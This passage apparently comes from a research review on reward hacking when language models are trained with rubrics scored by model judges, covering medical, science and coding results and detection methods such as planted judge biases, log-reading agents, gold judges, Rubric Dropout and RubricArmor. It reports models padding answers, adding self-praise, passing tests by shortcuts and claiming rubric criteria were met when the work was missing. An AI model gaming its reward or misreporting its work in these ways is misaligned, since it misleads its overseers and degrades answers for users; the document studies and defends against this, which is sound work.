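| Credited something the answer never stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the first dose is partial, and the answer recommends a partial dose without a reason |
| Accepted something related but less exact | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the risk of overcorrection, and the answer mentions side effects |

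The most common specific fault, at 32.9% of all errors, was crediting a criterion that required two things when the answer did only one. That share doesn't show how often a judge gets such compound criteria wrong, and it may be high partly because rubrics contain many of them.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. In the medical and scientific rubrics, the criteria vulnerable to these errors are those that require several things at once, an explicit explanation, or a precise claim.

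A policy can also exploit a judge by claiming to have done work that it hasn't done. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could still give these answers high scores. After 600 training steps, all eight answers got full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between answers within those groups.

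### When the judging is sound but the rubric is incomplete

The strong judge reduced judge error, but it didn't ensure that the answers got better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

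The table covers the 432 questions on which a majority of the panel chose a winner both times.

| | Untrained model preferred without the rubric | Trained model preferred without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained model preferred with the rubric** | 51 | 8 |
| **Trained model preferred with the rubric** | 304 | 69 |

On 304 of these questions, or 70%, the trained model won when the panel used the rubric and lost when it didn't. Judge error in training can't explain this, because the panel also found that the trained model met more of the criteria. The model had learned to satisfy the rubric, but the rubric left out some of what the panel valued when judging without it.

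Without the rubric, each judge rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and gave an overall score.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The rubrics help explain why, since 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "absence" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The largest gain was in safety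 disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could become bloated or misleading, but missing criteria may not be the only cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in medicine and attributes it to the weighted sum. Before training the model, the study edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

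The follow-up also trained models on the same criteria, combined differently, and evaluated them against separate criteria written by physicians. Training with the weighted sum lowered the score from 54.1 to 26.0, while training with a single overall score for the whole checklist lowered it to 36.7. The weighted sum therefore accounts for part of the drop in that experiment, but more than 60% of the drop remained without it. Incomplete criteria could explain some of the remainder.

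### Whether the judges were biased without the rubric

The central result depends on the panel's preferences when it judged without the rubric, and those preferences could also be biased. Length is the obvious concern, because the trained model's answers were nearly three times as long.

Model judges more often err in favour of long answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when a judge preferred one of two answers that people had rated equally good, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o sometimes chose long answers where people had preferred concise ones. Such a bias would have helped the trained model, so it can't explain why that model lost. It may partly explain the results of the run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which had the strongest preference for length relative to people in *PRIMEAPE*. Medical answers grew 4.1-fold under that judge and 2.8-fold under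 the stronger one.

But not every judge prefers long answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that a Claude model slightly preferred shorter answers and that GPT-4o was close to neutral. The instructions in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison also discouraged length. The panel had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several errors. In effect, the "rubric-free" judges had a generic rubric of five qualities, at least two of which penalize padding.

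The score for factual correctness also depends on length, because it counts errors instead of measuring the error rate. An answer with 20 claims, two of them false, would score 5 out of 7. An answer three times as long and equally accurate would have six false claims and score 1. Mahmoud and colleagues found that as answers met more presence criteria, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims barely changed. The correctness score therefore seems to fall mostly because the answers contain more claims. This still matters to patients, who would read more false claims.

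The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where the trained model's answers became only 1.7 times as long and the rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of the questions where both comparisons had a winner. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 57% of those questions, and the average overall score fell by only 0.24 points.

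*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with other models and two different judges. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge, without the rubric, preferred the untrained model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges nearly always preferred the trained model's writing, so a general dislike of rubric-trained answers can't explain these results. In science, though, the two judges led to opposite conclusions. Mahmoud and colleagues' result was also less decisive in science, where the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons in the strong-judge run.

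The physician-written criteria provide another check in medicine. When the follow-up halved the length limit in training, the answers became 42% shorter but scored 27.1 on those criteria, almost the same as before, so length alone is unlikely to explain the drop. However, a model applied the criteria, and some of them concern clarity. For a parent asking about a baby's fever, one criterion required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

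Biased judges probably don't fully explain the medical result, but the evidence in science is mixed. Neither study asked people to choose between the trained and untrained models' answers, so the 78.4% does not measure the share of patients or doctors who would prefer the untrained model.

### What carries over to code

In code, tests and a gated reward remove part of the problem, but models can exploit the tests too. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a monitor flagged 28.6% of a coding model's attempts, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, as passing the tests by a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix.

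Tests don't protect style in the same way. When every rollout passes, the quality score *q* determines which patches training reinforces, and both judge error and rubric gaps can distort it. In medicine, conciseness and relevance fell the most. Their nearest equivalents in code are readability and limited scope, so training would probably produce patches that are longer and change more than necessary. This is an inference from medicine, as are the two examples below.

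For judge error, suppose a criterion says "the patch uses `days_between` and removes the old overdue check". The model produces this:

```python
def is_overdue(invoice, today):
    return days_between(invoice.due, today) > 0

def _past_due(invoice, today):    # old check, nothing calls it now
    return today >= invoice.due
```

The patch passes its tests but meets only half of the criterion. A judge that gives full credit because the patch calls `days_between` has made the most common mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. If this happens often, the model earns no extra reward for deleting old code. The SWE Atlas results suggest that this would be a serious problem, because the models tested there often left refactors unfinished.

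As an example of a rubric gap, suppose a rubric has three criteria: the patch uses `days_between`, states in a comment or docstring that there is no fee on the due date, and keeps the rule in one place. Both versions below meet all three.

```python
# simpler
# No fee on the due date itself.
if days_between(invoice.due, today) > 0:
    charge_fee(invoice)

# same rubric score, more to maintain
class LateFeePolicy:
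    """Decides when a late fee applies. No fee on the due date itself."""

    def __init__(self, grace_days=0):
        self.grace_days = grace_days

    def applies(self, invoice, today):
        return days_between(invoice.due, today) > self.grace_days

if LateFeePolicy().applies(invoice, today):
    charge_fee(invoice)
```

The class adds a grace-period setting that nobody asked for. A perfect judge would still give both versions full marks, because no criterion mentions unnecessary structure. If the rubric also rewarded code that is easy to extend, the longer version would score higher. The model could learn to make small additions like this without ever failing a test.

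### Evidence from coding runs

Judges can be misled by the appearance of finished code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested judges on code in five programming languages, making superficial changes that didn't affect the program's behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 26.7 percentage points, and in some cases a judge accepted a wrong program that it had correctly rejected before the change. Larger models were not reliably more robust. *Bias in the Loop* cautions that such findings often cover only one kind of bias or one task. These results also concern correctness, which tests can check, and don't show whether a model would learn to make such changes during training.

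The Qwen Team found more direct evidence when it trained a model to build web pages with rubrics covering function, content, appearance and layout, among other qualities. When the judge scored pages without operating them, the model learned to write increasingly verbose CSS and JavaScript (the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour) to raise its score. When the judge clicked through each page in a browser, the code stayed about the same length and the model did better on test tasks.

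The Qwen Team does not separate errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. The browser-based judge also used a checklist, so its advantage suggests that the other judges had credited features that looked right in the code or a screenshot but didn't work. If so, judge error was at least part of the problem. The team shows the growth in length only as a curve and does not report whether programmers found the longer code harder to maintain.

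In Sun and colleagues' work on visual programs, a web page met all five code criteria although its footer covered a button. The example shows a gap in the rubric, but the page came from candidate training data, so it doesn't show a model learning to exploit that gap. A Cursor model left its reasoning in code comments, which may be a related case, but Cursor does not say whether a rubric encouraged this.

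No published study appears to have repeated Mahmoud and colleagues' full comparison on a coding model. In that comparison, stronger judges grade the same outputs with and without the rubric. Few studies of code quality could reveal a similar trade-off even by accident, because only 70 of the 628 that Kadam reviewed measured any quality besides the one they targeted.

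## Detecting and limiting rubric exploitation

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the training reward kept rising after the model had stopped improving, so a developer watching only that reward would have missed the problem. Four other studies, none of which trained a coding model, look for ways to detect this kind of exploitation or make it harder. Two mainly concern judge error (undeserved credit), and two mainly concern rubric gaps (missing criteria).

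### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias on purpose. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. A clean judge scores each answer against the rubric in the usual way, and a biased judge checks only for one planted feature, such as a sentence in which the answer praises itself. The reward is

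*reward = clean score + α × b*

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The main experiments set α to 0.5. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 that praises itself therefore earns 1.1, more than a better answer that scores 0.9 without self-praise. Training uses only the total, but the researchers record both parts and can see when they diverge.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench. On each set they planted four biases, one per run: particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to use warm closings on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because those features are rare in answers to those tasks.

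They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average reward exceeded the average clean score by a set amount and a set share of the top-scoring answers contained the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations of these two thresholds and used the most common result. With α at 0.5, a typical threshold of 0.10 for the gap between reward and clean score means that about a fifth of all answers earned the bonus.

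| Planted bias | Tasks | Exploitation starts (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

Wang and colleagues use *discoverability* to mean how quickly a model finds a bias. They explain it with the odds ratio in the last column, which compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so rewarding good answers would tend to discourage self-praise and delay its discovery. Warm closings were about equally common in both, so rewarding good answers would do little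 to discourage them.

The pattern is plausible, but it is based on only six runs. Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that it also holds for other values of α. With α at 0.3 and at 1.0, the fixed format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the particular words on HealthBench, but the model took more than 180 steps longer to exploit the format.

*Exploitability* is how quickly the feature spreads once the model has found it. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. On VerInstruct, the share with the fixed format took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, probably because the format is harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the favoured words every time but the format only 66% of the time.

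A bias that takes longer to discover can do more harm. Self-praise took the longest to discover on both sets of tasks and hurt the model most. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. A short trial run could easily miss such a problem.

### Reading the training logs

Developers of real models have only the combined reward, so they would have to recognize exploitation from the outputs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that tries to detect it from a training run's logs. The agent can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards at each step, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often that shortcut appears at different steps, and narrows down when it became common.

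Across the six runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference step by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed-format run, where exploitation grew so gradually that different thresholds gave starting points up to 142 steps apart. Given the same logs, Claude Code, a general coding agent, missed by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model it used. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The log-reading agent costs about five cents per run, which is cheap enough for routine use.

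All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Each run also had only one planted bias, and most of these left obvious traces, such as constant use of the word "empower". A coding model that slowly added needless structure to its patches would be harder to catch. The agent's diagnosis was also less reliable than its timing. In the run with warm closing phrases, it detected the exploitation only seven steps late but wrongly described the shortcut as padding with meta-commentary.

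### Checking with a second judge

A more direct check, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, is to grade some outputs again with a stronger judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did this every 20 training steps, using questions from outside the training set. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards. The stronger model, which they call the gold judge, was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. They tracked three measures:

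- the *gold score*, which is the rubric score according to the gold judge
- the *proxy–gold gap*, which is the training judge's score minus the gold score
- *overclaim*, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The training judge accepts eight, and the gold judge accepts only five of those eight. The gold score is 50%, the gap is 30 points and overclaim is 30%. If the gold judge also accepted a criterion that the training judge had rejected, the gap would shrink to 20 points, but overclaim would still be 30%.

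When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The divergence is more informative than the size of the gap, because if the gold judge were simply ten points stricter throughout, the two scores would rise and fall together.

A "gold" judge is still a model, if a stronger one, and its errors may change as the answers do. Late in the science training, every answer from the ordinary run reached the length limit. *Judging the Judges* found that a Claude model had a slight bias toward shorter answers, and a similar bias here could exaggerate the decline.

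Both judges also apply the same rubric, so the gap between their scores can reveal judge error but not a missing criterion. In this study, the gold score can reveal some missing criteria because the test questions and training questions had different rubrics. Physicians wrote the test rubrics for the medical questions.

For a coding model, the main obstacle would be cost. With 128 patches per training step, regrading 128 held-out patches every 20 steps with a judge 20 times as expensive would double the cost of judging.

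### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues use these measures to test a way of limiting exploitation. They argue that a fixed rubric is a stable target. Once a model finds a cheap way to satisfy a generic criterion such as "well organized", the trick pays off at every step. Their remedy is to remove a random selection of criteria each time. The ordinary reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, as in explicit aggregation. With dropout, it becomes

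*R′ = Σ mₖwₖsₖ ÷ Σ mₖwₖ*

where *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k*, *sₖ* is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not, and *mₖ* is 1 if the criterion stays and 0 if it goes. All the rollouts on a task face the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable, and the next step draws a new selection. At least three criteria always stay.

The table applies this to an invented rubric for the late-fee bug, dropping two of the five criteria. Patch B adds docstrings that only repeat the function names. Patch C adds a useful test and comment.

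| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses `days_between` | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
| Deletes the old overdue check | 2 | Met | Met | Met |
| Adds a test that fails on the unfixed code | 2 | – | – | Met |
| Explains why there is no fee on the due date | 1 | – | – | Met |
| Gives every function a docstring | 2 | – | Met | – |
| **Reward with all five criteria** | 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
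| **Reward without the test and docstring criteria** | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| **Reward without the deletion and explanation criteria** | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

There are ten ways to drop two of the five criteria. Patch B loses its lead over patch A in the four that drop the docstring criterion, while patch C loses its lead only in the one that drops both of its extra criteria.

Yang and colleagues describe the same effect mathematically. Let *dₖ* be the number of weighted points by which a patch beats its group's average on criterion *k*. If each criterion drops out independently with probability *f*, then before any division by the kept weight or the standard deviation,

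*average lead = (1 − f) × Σ dₖ*

*variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ dₖ²*

Dropout shrinks every patch's average lead by the same factor, so it doesn't change which patch is ahead on average. But it makes a lead noisier when the lead depends on fewer criteria. A four-point lead from one criterion has four times the variance of a four-point lead spread evenly over four. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion more than the learning of broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism. The same noise would also slow the learning of a single essential criterion with a high weight, so it would be sensible to exempt blockers from dropout, an option Yang and colleagues mention but did not test.

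The formula's denominator makes no difference if training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It would matter for a developer such as Cursor, which omits that division. In the example, the docstring criterion is worth 0.20 under the full rubric but 0.29 in the last row.

### How much dropout helped

The table compares ordinary training with training that drops about half the criteria, using Qwen3-8B. The gap is in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages. All figures except the highest gold score are averages over steps 400 to 600.

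| | Medical, ordinary | Medical, dropout | Science, ordinary | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gold score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Gold score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Proxy–gold gap | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Training reward | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout, and 21.5 points in the ordinary run. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5%, about ten points more than the dropout run later averaged. A developer who can afford a gold judge may therefore gain more from stopping at the right time than from dropout, though the two can be combined.

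The medical gains are also uncertain because Yang and colleagues trained nearly every configuration only once. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter medical model, which they trained twice with half the criteria dropped. They report a gain of 3.0 points from the first run, but the second scored 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. The seven-point gain in science is easier to believe because it is larger than that variation.

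Dropping too many criteria can hurt performance. With about 60% removed, the 8-billion-parameter medical model did slightly worse than with ordinary training. An alternative that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts did even worse, possibly because the model was learning to game those criteria.

Dropout needs no extra judge calls, because the judge already grades all the criteria in one call. The training reward also barely changed.

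Repeated criteria weaken dropout. Scale AI's generated rubric for the Matplotlib bug, for example, stated one requirement in three slightly different ways. If each criterion is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried *Block Dropout*, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. They report gold scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the second of two pairs of runs on the medical model, and in the first pair ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

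Rubric Dropout mainly addresses judge error by making undeserved credit less dependable. It cannot add a criterion the rubric lacks, so the model would still lose no reward for the needless `LateFeePolicy` class in the earlier example.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most harmful omissions from a rubric are the criteria needed to separate excellent answers from merely good ones.

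Their argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model produces an answer with a probability proportional to

*original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)*

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, training makes an answer with a reward of 1.0 about 150 times more likely relative to one with a reward of 0.5. The trained model therefore produces mostly high-reward answers, and mistakes in ranking poor answers hardly matter.

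Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, assuming quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a perfect reward gives a win rate of 90%. A reward that ranks the worse half of answers in reverse order still gives almost 90%, but reversing the order of the better half instead cuts the win rate to 60%.

The derivation assumes that the reward depends only on an answer's true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same reward. That excludes shortcuts like self-praise in CHERRL, which raise the reward without improving the answer. The theory explains why it matters to rank strong answers correctly, but it doesn't cover every form of exploitation.

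Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4.1 write a first rubric from the question alone. They use it to score a pool of answers from other models, then ask GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric so that it distinguishes between the two highest-scoring answers. They then rescore the pool and repeat.

One question describes a girl with fever, double vision and pain near the eye, who probably has an infected blood clot behind the eyes. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro included the diagnosis, a warning that it was an emergency and a recommendation for antibiotics, so each scored 18 out of 20. Only one mentioned the urgent scan needed to confirm the diagnosis. The revised rubric included the scan, among other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

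Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from different stages of this process. The table shows the health results. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer. The last column shows how often each rubric's scores matched GPT-4.1's choice between two strong answers, counting ties as wrong.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy on strong answers |
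|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Four strong pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Four strong pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

Better answers led to better rubrics and better models. The last row fits the theory less well, since accuracy on strong answers fell slightly while the trained model improved. In longer runs, models trained on the first rubrics, or on rubrics refined with only one pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Repeated refinement with varied strong answers delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it.

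Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to choose the winners, to avoid disagreements between writer and judge. Part of the gain in win rate may therefore reflect GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are a useful check because physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria.

This method addresses rubric gaps, but it could reproduce the imbalance Mahmoud and colleagues found, where most criteria rewarded including something. About 17% of the revisions required an explicit statement, while under 7% introduced penalties or prohibitions. GPT-4.1 also has to decide for itself which differences matter. If it is shown the `LateFeePolicy` class and the simpler fix, it might add a criterion against unrequested settings or reward the grace period as a thoughtful extra.

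### Attacking the rubric before training

Comparing strong answers reveals only the weaknesses that those answers happen to have. In October 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, proposed looking for weaknesses deliberately. (This is a different team from the one behind Rubric Dropout.) Their method, RubricArmor, automates something close to Cognition's reward hardening. It works in rounds:

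1. An attacker model writes an answer intended to meet every criterion while failing the task, and describes the flaw.
2. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric.
5. The judge confirms that the flawed answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria.

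The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repair adds a check for that error.

The attacks exploit gaps in the rubric, including criteria that are too vague. Repairing these gaps may also reduce judge error, because each criterion must test one thing and include the facts needed to judge it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the most common specific error was giving full credit when only half of a two-part criterion was met.

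Yang and colleagues first tested whether the rubrics gave higher scores to the better of two answers. They also tried the *Chasing the Tail* method on the same pairs. Theirs is the only one of the four studies to include code.

| Source of the rubric | Average of nine sets | JudgeBench Coding | RM-Bench Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 70.1% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% | 67.1% | 69.6% |
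| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 72.6% | 71.7% |

The gains on code were about half the average gain or less. The JudgeBench percentages are consistent with a set of only 73 pairs. If that is the size, RubricArmor's lead over the simplest rubric is two or three pairs. Neither set tests taste, since JudgeBench defines the better answer by correctness and RM-Bench varies the style of both answers to check that style doesn't affect the result.

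Concrete attacks seem important, since the average fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing an answer. The rubrics also improved without growing much, going from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on JudgeBench.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 general user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though its lead over *Chasing the Tail* was usually two points or less. They call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, but it is weak because their settings imply only about 47 training updates. In CHERRL, the earliest exploitation began at step 68, and in the Rubric Dropout study the medical gold score didn't peak until about step 240. The studies differ in other ways, but Yang and colleagues' training may have ended before serious exploitation could begin.

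The same model was also used as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a flaw it fails to detect could survive every round. The extra model calls happen only once per task, before training, but they would require more compute for a repository patch than for a short answer.

### What each method could catch in a patch

These methods work at different stages, so a developer could combine them. RubricArmor and *Chasing the Tail* improve the rubric before training, Rubric Dropout changes the reward during training, and a second judge or an agent that reads logs can monitor the run. The table applies them to the two faulty patches from the previous section. The entries are predictions, since none of the studies tested such patches.

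| Method | Old overdue check remains, but the judge gives full credit | Needless `LateFeePolicy` class, with no criterion against it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent | Could notice if old code remained more and more often | Could notice if new classes became common |
| Second judge, same rubric | Would catch it by reading the criterion strictly | Would miss it |
| Rubric Dropout | Would make the false credit less regular | Would have no direct effect |
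| *Chasing the Tail* | Could split the criterion into two | Could add a criterion if it judged the simpler patch better |
| RubricArmor | Could split the criterion into two | Would probably leave it alone |

RubricArmor would probably ignore the class because the patch works. An attack succeeds only if the flaw seriously harms the task, and the quality judge is instructed not to reject valid alternatives. That instruction protects correct answers from unfair criteria, but it also excludes many faults of taste. A developer could look for those faults by changing the attacker's goal from failing the task to writing a patch that passes the tests but that a maintainer would reject. The quality judge would then need to know what maintainers reject, which the rubric was supposed to specify.
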